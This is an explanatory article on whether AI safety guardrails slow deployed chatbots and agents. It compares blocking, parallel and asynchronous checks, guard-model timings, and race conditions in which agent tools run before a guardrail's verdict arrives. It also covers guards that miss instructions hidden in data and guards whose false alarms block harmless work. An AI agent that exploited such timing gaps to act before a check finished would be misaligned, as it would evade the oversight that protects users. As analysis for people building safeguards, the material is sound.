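# Do safety checks have to slow down deployed AI systems?

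## What does it mean for a safety check to add delay?

A safety check, or guardrail, is a component of an AI system that evaluates a request, an answer or a proposed action, and works separately from the model producing the answer. Companies that run chatbots, phone agents and similar products on large language models (models that write text one small piece, or token, at a time) use safety checks to catch requests for harmful help, private data in an answer, or actions that nobody authorised. Some checks are simple rules, such as a search for card numbers. Others are guard models, which are separate models, usually smaller than the main one, that developers have trained or prompted to classify text as acceptable or not. Both kinds return a verdict, which may be a pass or block, a score, or an instruction to redact something or escalate to a person.

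A safety check takes time to produce a verdict. People usually assume the user has to wait that whole time, but some engineers say that in most cases the user doesn't have to wait at all.

### Where the checks sit

Suppose a customer types "cancel order 123" into a shop's assistant. The software passes the message to the main model, which first issues a tool call to look up the order. A tool call is a structured instruction that the surrounding software carries out, in this case a database query. The software returns the result to the model, which issues a second call to cancel the order and then writes a confirmation.

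OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of its documentation for building agents (systems in which a model takes actions as well as writing text), describes a check for each of these points. An input guardrail reads the customer's message, tool guardrails check each call before and after it runs, and an output guardrail reads the final answer. For actions such as cancellations, the run can also pause until a person approves. With two tool calls, this short exchange needs six automated checks, in addition to any human approval. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. The text that a tool returns also needs checking. In *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, Bhavsar warns that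 "poisoned" data from a database can compromise a model just as a hostile user can.

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. They group checks by whether they run before the model, during its computation or after it has answered. They define the delay a check adds as the average response time of the system with the guardrail minus that of the model alone. They expect checks on the answer to add more delay than the others, because these have to wait for the answer.

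### The usual view and Quiq's objection

Most product documentation describes a trade-off between safety and speed. Cloudflare, whose gateway relays customers' traffic to AI models, warns in *Usage considerations* that turning on guardrails typically adds about 500 ms to a request, and asks customers to consider this when "balancing safety and performance". NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that average latency in a test chatbot rose with each added layer of checks, from 0.91 seconds with none to 1.44 seconds with all of them.

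The assumption affects which checks get built. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, considered using a separate model call for each safety rule. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, lists latency among the drawbacks, along with rate limits and cost. The team chose a single call that checks the answer against all the rules at once, accepting that the check would be less transparent and that its complicated prompt might fail.

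Some engineers who hold this view consider the delay minor. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for guarding agents, sets a "transparency budget" that limits the check to a small, fixed fraction of the application's total time, so that users do not notice it. The application still has to wait for the check, and engineers work to shorten that wait.

Quiq, a company that sells customer-service agents, disputes the assumption it sums up as "Add a guardrail, add latency". It says the latency problem "is not structural; it's scheduling". Its voice product converts speech to text, has a language model compose a reply, and converts the reply back to speech. The supervision, fact-checking and compliance checks all run alongside this work and can only cancel it. Quiq says that when everything passes, the checks add zero latency because the work is already done when they return their verdicts.

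When a request passes a safety check, the check doesn't change the answer. If most customers ask harmless questions, a system that waits for each check to finish before starting work delays nearly everyone to save computation on the few requests it will refuse. It could instead start work immediately and discard it if the request fails the check.

Quiq sells the system it describes, so it has a commercial interest in being right; SiliconANGLE's *Quiq extends its AI agent platform into voice* (2026) reported the product's launch that May. But OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a programming tutorial first published in December 2023, had already recommended starting the guardrail and the main model together, and OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* calls this arrangement a common design for minimising latency. Quiq's claim covers only elapsed time, and only the case in which every check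 passes.

### Critical path and slack

Two terms that project planners have used since the late 1950s can help show when a safety check adds delay. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, which determines when the result arrives. Slack is how late a step can run without delaying the result.

Eaton, Stewart and colleagues at Google apply the first idea to online services in *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing*. They define the critical path of a request as the steps that blocked progress on the response. When several steps run in parallel, only the slowest is on the critical path. In their example, a component computes for 5 ms, waits 20 ms for a second component, computes for another 8 ms, and then waits 2 ms for a third. In sequence, this takes 35 ms. If the two waits run in parallel, the total falls to 33 ms and the 2 ms wait is no longer on the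 critical path. Assuming both waits start together, the shorter one has 18 ms of slack, so it could take up to 20 ms without delaying the response.

The example also shows that taking a step off the critical path may save little time. The saving is at most the length of that step, here 2 ms out of 35. Once a step is off the path, speeding it up does not make the product any faster.

Measuring delay requires deciding when the result "arrives", and for language models there are two reasonable answers. Many assistants stream, meaning they show or speak the answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it. How fast they feel to the user then depends mostly on the time to first token, which Anthropic's *Reducing latency* defines as the time from sending the prompt to the model's first token. *Optimize streaming responses and time-to-first-token for agent interactions*, from Amazon's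 cloud division, AWS, recommends recording both the model's first token and the first output that reaches the user, because the gap between them shows how much time is spent outside the model. That gap includes any checks that run one after another before the model starts, and streaming does not shorten it. According to AWS, users tolerate a gap of hundreds of milliseconds in text chat and far less in voice, while time to first token doesn't matter for a batch job with no user watching.

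A check can delay the first visible text much more than it delays the complete answer. Suppose a model produces its first token after 600 ms and finishes its answer after 4 seconds, but the system holds everything back until a 150 ms check has read the complete answer. Total response time rises from 4,000 to 4,150 ms, so the extra delay under Wang and colleagues' formula would be 150 ms. But the user, who used to see text after 600 ms, now sees nothing until 4,150 ms. Cloudflare handles streaming requests this way on some of its gateway's endpoints, buffering the full response, evaluating it, and sending it in one piece.

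### Three arrangements

Let *g* be the time a check takes, and *m* the time until the main model has something to release. *m* is the time to the first token if the assistant streams its answer, to the end of the answer if it does not, and to a complete instruction if the model is calling a tool. Suppose for now that the check reads only the user's request, so it can start when the model does.

A blocking check must finish before the main work starts, so the user waits for both, a total of *g* + *m*. If the check refuses a request, the main model does no work on it. OpenAI recommends this mode when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high.

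In a parallel check with held output, the check and the model start together, but the system doesn't show or act on the model's output until the verdict arrives. The wait is max(*g*, *m*), the longer of the two times. The code in OpenAI's tutorial works this way. It launches both calls and returns the model's answer only if the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, it cancels the model's call and sends a stock refusal. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes a similar feature in the company's guardrail software. The check adds no delay if generation takes longer than the check, but the system has to discard the tokens that the model generates for unsafe requests.

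With an asynchronous check, the system releases output as soon as it is ready, then stops or withdraws it if the check finds a problem. The wait is just *m*, but anything released before the check finishes reaches the user unchecked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that when output checks run during streaming, text that breaks the rules may appear briefly before the guardrail triggers.

Vendors use these words inconsistently, so the labels matter less than whether anything can leave the system before the check finishes. OpenAI's tutorial introduces the held-output design under the heading "Embrace async", while AWS uses "asynchronous" for filtering that may let a token reach the user and retract it later. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, another page of the agent toolkit's documentation, describes input checks that run in parallel by default, so the model may already have run tools by the time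 a check fails. That mode can hold back the answer and still let an action through. Quiq says its checks can only cancel, which fits either a held or an asynchronous design.

The calculations below are for a model that needs 600 ms, first with a 150 ms check and then with a slow 1,500 ms check.

| Arrangement | Wait | *g* = 150 ms, *m* = 600 ms | *g* = 1,500 ms, *m* = 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | *g* + *m* | 750 ms | 2,100 ms |
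| Parallel check with held output | max(*g*, *m*) | 600 ms | 1,500 ms |
| Asynchronous check | *m* | 600 ms | 600 ms, then 900 ms of unchecked output |

With the fast check, Quiq's figure of zero added delay is exact. The check finishes 450 ms before the model has any output to release, so holding the output for the verdict doesn't make the user wait longer. An asynchronous check would be no faster for the user.

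The slow check takes longer than the model, so it determines how long the user waits when the two run in parallel. Running them in parallel still saves 600 ms compared with blocking (the saving is always the shorter of the two times), but the user waits 900 ms longer than for the model alone. Only the asynchronous check avoids that wait, but it lets the user see output for 900 ms before the check finishes. A model writing 50 tokens a second would display about 45 tokens in that time, enough for a sentence or two.

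Whether a check adds delay depends on both its own duration and *m*, so the answer can change even if the check stays the same. If a faster model reduces *m* from 600 ms to 100 ms, a 150 ms check that previously added no delay now adds 50 ms.

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails with a language model that ran on encrypted text, so that the server never saw what the user wrote. Each guardrail ran on a second graphics processor while the model generated its response. None added any latency, because every check finished before the model had generated its 200 tokens. The conditions were favourable, since computation on encrypted data is slow and the system released only finished responses. However, the guard model, Meta's Llama Guard, needed about 140 GiB of additional memory when run separately.

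Min and colleagues left out guardrails that read the finished answer because these can begin only after generation and so add directly to the total. A check on the request can start when the model starts, but a check on an answer or a tool call can't start until *m* has passed. If the system then holds the output for the check, the simple formula no longer applies and the wait is *m* + *g*, which running the check in parallel was meant to avoid. The second example in OpenAI's tutorial adds a moderation check on the answer. The request check still overlaps with the model, but the answer check runs afterwards. If each check takes 150 ms and the model takes 600 ms, the user again waits 750 ms.

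Quiq lists fact-checking among the checks that add no delay, but a fact-check can only run on text the system has already generated. To avoid a delay, the system has to do other work while the check runs, such as generating the rest of the answer, converting text to speech, or starting the next step of a longer task. Some of this work can be discarded without harm, but some of it, like the cancelled order, has already changed something outside the system by the time the check finishes. When does the system have other work to do during a check, and when may it do that work before it has the result?

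## How long do checks take when the system waits for them?

The delay depends on the check. In measurements published in 2025 and 2026, a single check took anywhere from less than a tenth of a millisecond to 19 seconds. Most of these measurements come from software agents that use the conventional arrangement, waiting for a check before each tool call, so they show the delay when nobody tries to hide it.

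### Fixed rules

The quickest checks compare text with a list of rules and use no model. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one for agents that run commands on a computer. Before a command runs, the software undoes common ways of disguising it, such as storing part of its name in a variable, and compares the result with 42 text patterns and 170 rules. On an Apple M4 processor, without using a graphics processor (GPU), this core step took a median of 0.3 ms. The whole check took 1.72 ms because it also reviews the session's earlier actions and suggests safer versions of risky commands.

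For comparison, Yang gave the same 300 test actions to DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, with a short prompt asking for a verdict. The median wait was 1,345 ms, about 780 times as long as with the rules. Yang reached the model over the internet and estimates that the round trip took 200 to 600 ms of that. Even without the network, the model would take hundreds of times as long.

The rules also gave the right verdict more often than DeepSeek-V3, in 95.0% of cases against 82.3%, though Yang wrote both the rules and the test. The rules missed 5.4% of the actions that should have been blocked and flagged 2.3% of the safe ones, while DeepSeek-V3 missed only 2.3% but flagged 7.5%. A crude list of 50 patterns took only 0.05 ms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. Rules suit commands because commands have a fixed grammar. A harmful request in ordinary language can be phrased in endless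 ways, so most checks on conversation use a model.

Yang also tried having DeepSeek-V3 check every action the rules did not block. The median delay rose to 1,461 ms on the 300 actions but was only 8.6 ms on a second set of 630. The second figure is misleadingly low because more than half of those 630 actions were attacks, and the rules blocked most of them immediately, without calling the model. The actions that the model did check waited about 1.6 seconds on average. In ordinary use almost every action is harmless, so almost every action would have to wait for the model.

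### Small classifiers and single-pass guard models

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard for AI agents takes an average of 25 ms per call, measured from start to finish across four sets of agent tasks. The guard uses a small neural network to score each proposed action. A language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) first converts the text into lists of numbers, without generating any text itself. The small network then updates a running summary of the session at each step and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk building up over several steps. Because the summary has a fixed size, the guard doesn't have to reread the whole session each time. Lin and colleagues trained the guard on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

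Single-pass guard models are larger. They read the text once and write a label of a few tokens, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The usual reference point is Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that it took 0.15 seconds per agent step on an A40, an older and slower GPU. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports 0.111 seconds per query on an H100, for chat prompts and answers. Lin and colleagues tested the newer Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and measured 0.13 to 0.45 seconds per call, depending on the tasks.

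A person typing to a chatbot would hardly notice one such check, but the wait is easier to notice on a phone call or when an agent makes dozens of tool calls.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

Some guard models write a short analysis before they give a verdict. Chen and colleagues built one called Safety Sentry, which reads an agent's proposed action together with the user's task and preferences, reasons about it in text, and then chooses to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. They timed it on 277 tool-use steps from 50 test cases, on the same A40 used for Llama Guard 3. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step for its own work.

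Safety Sentry has half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but takes ten times as long to run a check because it writes more text, an average of 78 tokens compared with 3. A language model can process its whole input in one pass because all the words are already there, but it needs a separate pass for each token it writes because each token depends on the ones before it.

Sai and colleagues timed two guard models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the H100. GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard, wrote 289 tokens per query and took 4,408 ms, while Llama Guard 3 wrote fewer than 4 tokens and took 111 ms. Each additional token therefore took about 15 ms, so GuardReasoner spent nearly all its time writing. A version of GuardReasoner with 3 billion parameters still took 3,801 ms, so making the model smaller saves much less time than making it write less.

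The time per token also depends heavily on hardware and software. Safety Sentry's figures work out at about 20 ms per token. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard of similar size to check tool calls. It wrote 196 tokens in 600 ms, or about 3 ms per token, producing two and a half times as much text as Safety Sentry in well under half the time. They ran it on vLLM, software designed to generate text quickly, and the gap probably has more to do with hardware and software than with the design of either guard.

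Safety Sentry takes 1.42 seconds longer than Llama Guard 3 by Chen and colleagues' own measurements, although they describe the difference as "a fraction of a second". In return, the user gets a reason for the decision and, where needed, a question to answer. Safety Sentry writes its decision before the reason, so software can avoid some of the wait by acting on the decision as soon as it appears.

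Other designs do even more work per check. GuardAgent writes and runs a new program for every check, which took 5.3 to 7.0 seconds per call in Lin and colleagues' tests. SafePred, which uses a language model to predict an action's consequences, took 7.3 to 19.4 seconds.

### Reasoning without writing

If writing out its reasoning takes up a guard's time, the guard might reason without writing the reasoning out. CoLaGuard, which Sai and colleagues propose, does this using hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position before it picks a word. Normally the model turns the hidden state into a word and takes that word as its next input. CoLaGuard instead feeds the hidden state back in, blended with an average of the words the model considers likely. It repeats this six times and then writes only the labels.

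A model needs training to do this usefully. Sai and colleagues first trained theirs to write out its reasoning in steps, using examples from stronger models. Starting with the first step, they then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, and retrained the model after each replacement until no written reasoning remained. They chose six hidden steps because about 80% of the training examples had six or fewer reasoning steps.

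On the H100, CoLaGuard took 342 ms per query, 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner's 4,408 ms. The two were about equally accurate, with average F1 scores over ten tests of 83.78 for CoLaGuard and 83.77 for GuardReasoner. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Llama Guard 3 was three times faster than CoLaGuard but scored 75.55.

The reasoning explains less of that lead than the averages suggest. When Sai and colleagues ran the trained CoLaGuard with no hidden steps, it still scored 80.92. Nearly two thirds of its advantage over Llama Guard 3 therefore didn't depend on the reasoning, and presumably came from its training data. Half of the ten tests also draw on the same collections as that data. Llama Guard 3 did better on three of the five tests that used only prompts, but had a lower average because it did badly on the other two. A team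 that can't wait 342 ms might get much of the benefit by training a single-pass guard on better examples.

CoLaGuard's hidden steps still run one after another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces a guard, LR-Guard, that avoids this. LR-Guard learned from a process in which a model writes the case for a prompt being safe, then the case for its being unsafe, and then compares them. It has 32 reserved positions in its input for these three stages and processes them all in a single pass. On an H100 handling one prompt at a time, LR-Guard reached a decision without written reasoning in 70 ms, while the model that wrote out all three stages took 9,360 ms. LR-Guard's F1 was higher than that model's in six of nine comparisons and lower in three, by at most 1.4 points.

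Islam and colleagues also report 25 ms per prompt when the GPU handles 50 prompts together. This figure is the time for the whole batch divided by 50, and it is useful for working out how many GPUs to buy. A user whose prompt is in the batch waits roughly as long as the whole batch takes, which is about 1.2 seconds.

Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases picked up in training may be harder to detect when the guard doesn't write down its reasons. LR-Guard can write an explanation on request, which brings the total to 2.8 seconds. Because it does this after making its decision, a system can release a harmless request immediately and save the explanation for cases that somebody wants to review. However, the explanation is a reconstruction and doesn't affect the verdict.

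### What a faster check gives up

Shrinking a guard model can lower its score slightly or substantially. CoLaGuard with 3 billion parameters scored 0.36 points below the version with 8 billion, and saved only 23 ms. In the results that Islam and colleagues collected, Llama Guard 3's F1 on two sets of prompts fell from about 77 to below 50 when the model shrank from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion.

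Using a fast guard on a job it wasn't trained for can cause a larger loss. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on individual tool calls. It scored 82.3 when the task was openly malicious, compared with 75.2 for StepGuard. But it scored only 26.1 when the danger came from instructions hidden in the data the agent was reading, while StepGuard scored 93.0. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, and a bank transfer to the wrong account contains none. A verdict in 0.15 seconds is of little use for an agent that reads other people's emails if the guard misses most of these attacks.

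DreamGuard is the fastest of the model-based guards here, but it can raise many false alarms. It interrupted 3.7% of safe runs on the kind of task it was trained for. On AgentDojo, a test with tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, it interrupted 29.4%, while the slower Llama Guard 4 interrupted 6.3%. Lin and colleagues had set DreamGuard's thresholds on the first kind of task and did not change them for AgentDojo. They expect that adjusting the thresholds for each new setting would help.

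### The same delay in different tasks

How much a 600 ms check slows a system depends on how long the system takes without it. StepGuard checked an average of 4.22 tool calls per AgentDojo task, which adds up to 2.53 seconds. Zheng and colleagues report this as 7.24% of the total task time, so the whole task took about 35 seconds. The same check would add 16% to each step of an agent that needs 3.75 seconds per step, like the one Chen and colleagues used. It would double the wait for a chatbot that begins its answer after 600 ms.

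Published percentages also differ in whether the guard's time is divided by the total time or by the time the agent would need alone. The second method always gives a larger number, and the gap widens as guards get slower. The table shows both percentages for five guards.

| Guard | Agent and tasks | Added to the agent's own time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | Qwen3.6 on AgentDojo | 8% | 7% |
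| Safety Sentry | GPT-5.5 on business software | 42% | 30% |
| QuadSentinel | Magentic-One on AgentHarm | 33% | 25% |
| ShieldAgent | Magentic-One on AgentHarm | 62% | 38% |
| GuardAgent | Magentic-One on AgentHarm | 124% | 55% |

The last three rows come from *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which ran a team of cooperating agents on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. The agents alone took 10,699 seconds. GuardAgent, which writes a new program for each check, added 13,302 seconds, more than doubling the running time. QuadSentinel added 3,550 seconds, although it uses four components built on OpenAI's hosted models and checks the messages between agents as well as their actions.

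QuadSentinel keeps a list of facts about the situation, such as whether a message contains a password. To save time, it updates only the facts that seem relevant at each step, about 10% of the list, plus any that a rule requires. Updating every fact made the guard less accurate, raising the share of harmless cases it blocked from 2.3% to 7.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant facts confusing the final judgement.

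A check's verdict can also change how long the rest of the task takes. Zheng and colleagues ran the same agent with ShieldAgent-THU, a different guard from the ShieldAgent in the table. It took 896 ms per call and checked 5.86 calls per task instead of 4.22. Its reported 12.04% share of task time implies a total of about 44 seconds. The added checking time accounts for less than 3 of the additional 9 seconds. The agent's own work accounts for the rest, probably because a blocked call goes back to the agent, which then tries something else. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, ShieldAgent-THU allowed only 42.3% of safe actions.

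False alarms cause even longer delays when the guard can ask a person. Safety Sentry asked for confirmation on 5% of the steps it should have executed without asking. If a user takes 30 seconds to reply, these questions add an average of 1.5 seconds to every harmless step, about as much as the guard's own running time. On an email service it wasn't trained on, the rate was 16.5%, which would add about 5 seconds. For a guard like this, reducing false alarms could save more time than faster hardware.

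A guard's verdict can also shorten a task. With SeerGuard, another guard for agents, the average task took 3.35 minutes instead of 3.49, or about 8 seconds less. The checks take time, so the agent must have done less work. A guard can reduce that work by stopping a bad run early, and it could also steer the agent away from a mistake that it would later have to repair. On tasks where risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard's successful interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the first hazardous action. At 3.75 seconds per step, stopping the run at that point saves about 14 seconds, plus the time for everything the agent would have done afterwards.

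An average like this can fall even when ordinary users wait longer. Suppose a guard adds 10 seconds to every task and stops one task in ten, three minutes early. The average falls by 8 seconds, much as it did with SeerGuard, but users whose tasks finish each wait 10 seconds longer. To find out whether a guard speeds up legitimate work, a test has to compare times on tasks that the agent completed both with and without the guard.

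### Running several checks together

Most products need more than one check. Checks that don't need each other's results can start together, and as with any steps that run in parallel, only the slowest then determines the wait:

*g* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

Five 150 ms checks take 750 ms in sequence and 150 ms in parallel. Running checks in parallel saves much less when one check takes most of the time. A rule check of 2 ms, Llama Guard 3 at 150 ms and Safety Sentry at 1,570 ms take 1,722 ms in sequence and 1,570 ms in parallel. Llama Guard could then take 1.4 seconds longer, or the product could add another check of up to 1.5 seconds, without making anyone wait longer.

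Starting the calls together would largely address the GOV.UK Chat team's concern about the latency of a separate call for each safety rule. The team's concerns about cost and rate limits would remain, because the number of calls stays the same. The checks also need enough computing capacity to run at the same time. Two guards that share a busy GPU slow each other down, which reduces the time saved.

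Some checks have to run one after another because each depends on the previous result, so their times add up. In QuadSentinel, one component establishes the facts, a second tests them against the rules, and a third decides what to do about any violation.

The wait also depends on the verdict. If any single check can block a request, the system can refuse as soon as one fails, but it can't approve the request until all of them pass. Harmless requests therefore always wait for the slowest check.

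Running checks at the same time does not reduce their combined false alarms. If five checks each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop almost 10%. Yang saw the same effect with two checks. Combining the rules with DeepSeek-V3 and taking the stricter verdict cut missed attacks from 5.4% to 0.8%, but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. Starting both at once would have saved about 2 ms, since the rules take almost no time. The user would still have waited more than a second for the model's verdict, with the agent idle.

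## Can a request be checked while the model is already working on it?

Software can send a user's request to the check and to the main model at the same time, so the model can start working without waiting for the check. An agent, however, has to wait while a check judges one of its actions.

### Starting both at once

NVIDIA sets out the sequence in its documentation for speculative generation, the parallel mode of its guardrail software. The check and the main model start together. The model reads the prompt, which produces nothing visible, and then begins to write. What happens next depends on which of the two finishes first:

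- If the check finishes first and rejects the request, the software cancels the model's call and sends a refusal.
- If the check finishes first and approves the request, the software waits for the model, as it would have done without a check.
- If the model finishes first, the software keeps the answer until the verdict arrives, then either passes it on or discards it.

With a 600 ms model and a 150 ms check, a user whose request fails gets a refusal after 150 ms.

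Most products also check the answer, and both checks often run on another company's servers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total time for the usual sequence as the request check (*q*), the model (*m*) and the answer check (*a*) added together, plus a network delay (*n*) for each check, or *q* + *m* + *a* + 2*n*. If the request check runs alongside the model, the total becomes max(*q* + *n*, *m*) + *a* + *n*. With 150 ms checks, a 600 ms model and a 40 ms network delay, the wait falls from 980 ms to 790 ms. The request check no longer adds any delay, and the answer check adds the remaining 190 ms.

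NVIDIA's feature is experimental and works only for answers sent in one piece. If a developer asks for streaming, the software checks the request before starting the model and logs a warning. Other products combine parallel checking with streaming. Writer, which sells tools for running and supervising agents, has a "during-call" mode that starts streaming immediately if the check has finished by the time the model begins its answer. Otherwise, streaming starts when the check ends. Because the check covers only the request, it need not delay the rest of the answer once the request has passed.

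Starting both calls together takes some care in the code. The functions in OpenAI's tutorial are meant to run in parallel, but its log shows the guardrail finishing before the model's call begins. Both functions use the ordinary version of OpenAI's client library, which halts the whole program until a reply arrives, so the calls run one after the other. When a user asks about horses, a forbidden topic, the program gets the guardrail's verdict, then requests a complete answer from the model, and only then refuses. The user waits longer than with a blocking check, which would have refused as soon as the verdict arrived, and the developer pays for an answer that nobody sees. The library's asynchronous client would fix this. The mistake is easy to miss because the program gives the right replies either way, and only the order of events in the log shows the problem.

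### Thinking, speaking and acting

Uniphore builds voice agents for companies, and its software sends the caller's words to the guardrails and the language model at the same time. Its *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents* argues that the guardrails don't need to delay the model's processing as long as they can stop it from acting, which for a phone agent means running a tool or speaking to the caller.

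While the check runs, the model can plan its reply, choose a tool and fill in the details of the call, and the surrounding software can confirm that the tool exists and that the details have the right form. If the request passes, the tool call is ready to run. If the model has written a reply to be spoken instead, the software keeps the text in a buffer and sends it to the speech system once the request passes.

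Many current models write reasoning tokens, which the user usually doesn't see, before they write the answer. This gives a request check more time to finish before the model has anything to release. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines "time to first token", which ends at the first reasoning token if the model returns them, and "time to first answer token", which includes all the reasoning. The check has until the first answer token if the product hides the reasoning, but it has to finish before the first reasoning token if the product shows it, because reasoning about a harmful request may include harmful details.

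The extra time can be enough for a fairly slow guard to finish without adding delay. The agent that Chen and colleagues timed took 3.75 seconds to produce each step. CoLaGuard takes 342 ms, so it would finish long before the agent did. GuardReasoner would still add about 0.7 seconds because it takes 4.4 seconds.

Long prompts leave time for the check even when the model doesn't reason. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI measured the time to first token with reasoning turned off. Based on its fitted curves, the wait for a 50,000-token prompt ranged from 0.9 seconds (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 2.8 seconds (Claude Opus 5). A 150 ms check would take about a sixth of the shortest wait.

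But nearly all the text in those prompts was new to the model. In an ongoing conversation, the provider can store the model's work on earlier messages and process only the latest one, which shortens the wait and leaves less time for the check. The guard may also slow down as the conversation grows if it has to reread everything. In Writer's no-code chat apps, the guardrails read only the last message. This keeps the text short, but such a guard could miss a harmful request that a user spreads over several messages.

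Uniphore aims to check requests in less than 50 ms. It says that guard models with 8 billion or more parameters take at least 600 ms, and it prefers classifiers with 67 million or 307 million parameters, which take 40 to 50 ms. The 600 ms figure looks high for a guard that outputs only a label, since Chen and colleagues measured 150 ms for Llama Guard 3 on an older GPU. The 50 ms target also seems stricter than Uniphore's own argument requires, because the check only has to finish before the model stops reasoning. A 150 ms guard would add no delay if the model reasons for at least that long. The smaller classifiers make the most sense for phone agents that answer with little or no reasoning.

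### Checks that have to come first

A model's thinking can have effects outside the system, contrary to what Uniphore's principle assumes. Sending a prompt to another company's model discloses its contents to that company, so a check meant to keep card numbers from the model provider has to finish before the call. Writer therefore runs its built-in check for personal and financial data first. Some guardrails are also outside services, so Writer explains how customers can run its check before those too.

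A check that rewrites the request also has to come first, because in a parallel design the model is already processing the original. Fiddler's guardrail for personal data and passwords can redact text before or after the call to the model, but during the call it can only accept or reject. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library similarly places masking of personal data before the call and jailbreak detection alongside it.

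NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that if one check rewrites the request while others are reading it, the results can depend on which check runs first. NVIDIA advises running such checks in sequence.

### How tools ran before the verdict in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the model may use tokens and run tools before a guardrail triggers.

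Suppose a customer types "cancel order 123". The model needs 600 ms to issue the call that looks up the order, the lookup takes 100 ms, and the model needs another 600 ms to issue the cancellation, so the cancellation starts after 1,300 ms. A check that starts at the same time as the model and takes 150 ms can stop the run before either tool starts. If the check takes 1,500 ms, the cancellation starts 200 ms before the check can reject the request.

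Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Race conditions are hard to find by testing. A check that normally takes 150 ms will stop the tools in every test, but will fail to stop them if it takes two seconds in deployment.

The SDK could also let tools run after a guardrail had rejected a request. In mid-2025 a developer, adeelmc, reported in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised* that a guardrail had correctly rejected a request and raised an error, but OpenAI's activity log showed the agent's tools running afterwards. The developer had expected the error to stop everything and pointed to the security risk and the cost.

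OpenAI added a blocking option later in 2025. When a developer turns off parallel running for a guardrail, the agent doesn't start until the check has passed, so it uses no tokens and runs no tools on a rejected request. Guardrails still run in parallel by default, although the example in OpenAI's documentation, a homework-checking agent, uses the blocking option.

OpenAI also fixed problems with the parallel mode in at least two releases. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, a copy of the release notes from early 2026, lists a fix that cancels the model's work when a parallel input guardrail triggers. A few months later, NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* listed another fix, which stops tools in streamed runs once the software detects that a guardrail has triggered.

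Both fixes apply only after the verdict, so a tool can still start before it, which is why the warning is still in the documentation. Cancelling also may not stop a tool that is already running. Since version 0.8.0, the SDK has run ordinary Python tools on separate worker threads, and Python has no normal way to interrupt a function on a thread. If the function is halfway through sending an email when the guardrail triggers, the email will probably still go out.

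### Holding the effects

The harm in this history comes from letting tools run before the check has finished, not from running the check in parallel. Writer's during-call mode also runs the check alongside the model, but holds the response until both have finished. A tool call is part of the model's response, so the customer's software normally can't carry it out until Writer releases it.

The two products behave differently partly because they sit in different places. Writer's software sits between the agent and the model and handles one model call at a time, so all of the model's output passes through it. An input guardrail in the Agents SDK runs alongside the whole agent, which may call the model and use tools several times before a slow check finishes. To keep tools from acting before then, the SDK would have to pause at the first tool call until the check was done.

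Developers can build that pause themselves by programming a tool guardrail to wait for the verdict on the user's request. The model would still read and plan during the check. This works for tools developers write themselves. OpenAI's documentation says that tool guardrails don't cover its hosted tools or the built-in ones for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Those can do some of the worst damage, so an agent that uses them needs a blocking check on the request or some other safeguard, such as human approval.

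Users can also see text before the checks finish. Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) reports that this happens when developers turn on streaming, which shows text as the model writes it, and concludes that guardrails and streaming are "architecturally incompatible". Writer's product is a counterexample for checks on the request, since it streams answers and holds back only the start of each one.

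Holding a response until the check finishes doesn't guarantee that the model stops when the check fails. LiteLLM makes a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. Its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a parallel mode in which a rejected answer never reaches the user, but the model still finishes writing it and the customer pays full price. This happens because LiteLLM starts the check and the model with a standard Python function that reports an error from one task without cancelling the other. LiteLLM therefore recommends using this guardrail in parallel mode only for logging. For blocking, it recommends checks before and after the model call.

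### What the discarded work costs

A parallel check wastes whatever the model does on requests that the check then rejects. The average waste per request is

wasted work = *f* × *W*

where *f* is the share of requests that the check flags and *W* is the work the model does on a flagged request before the software cancels it.

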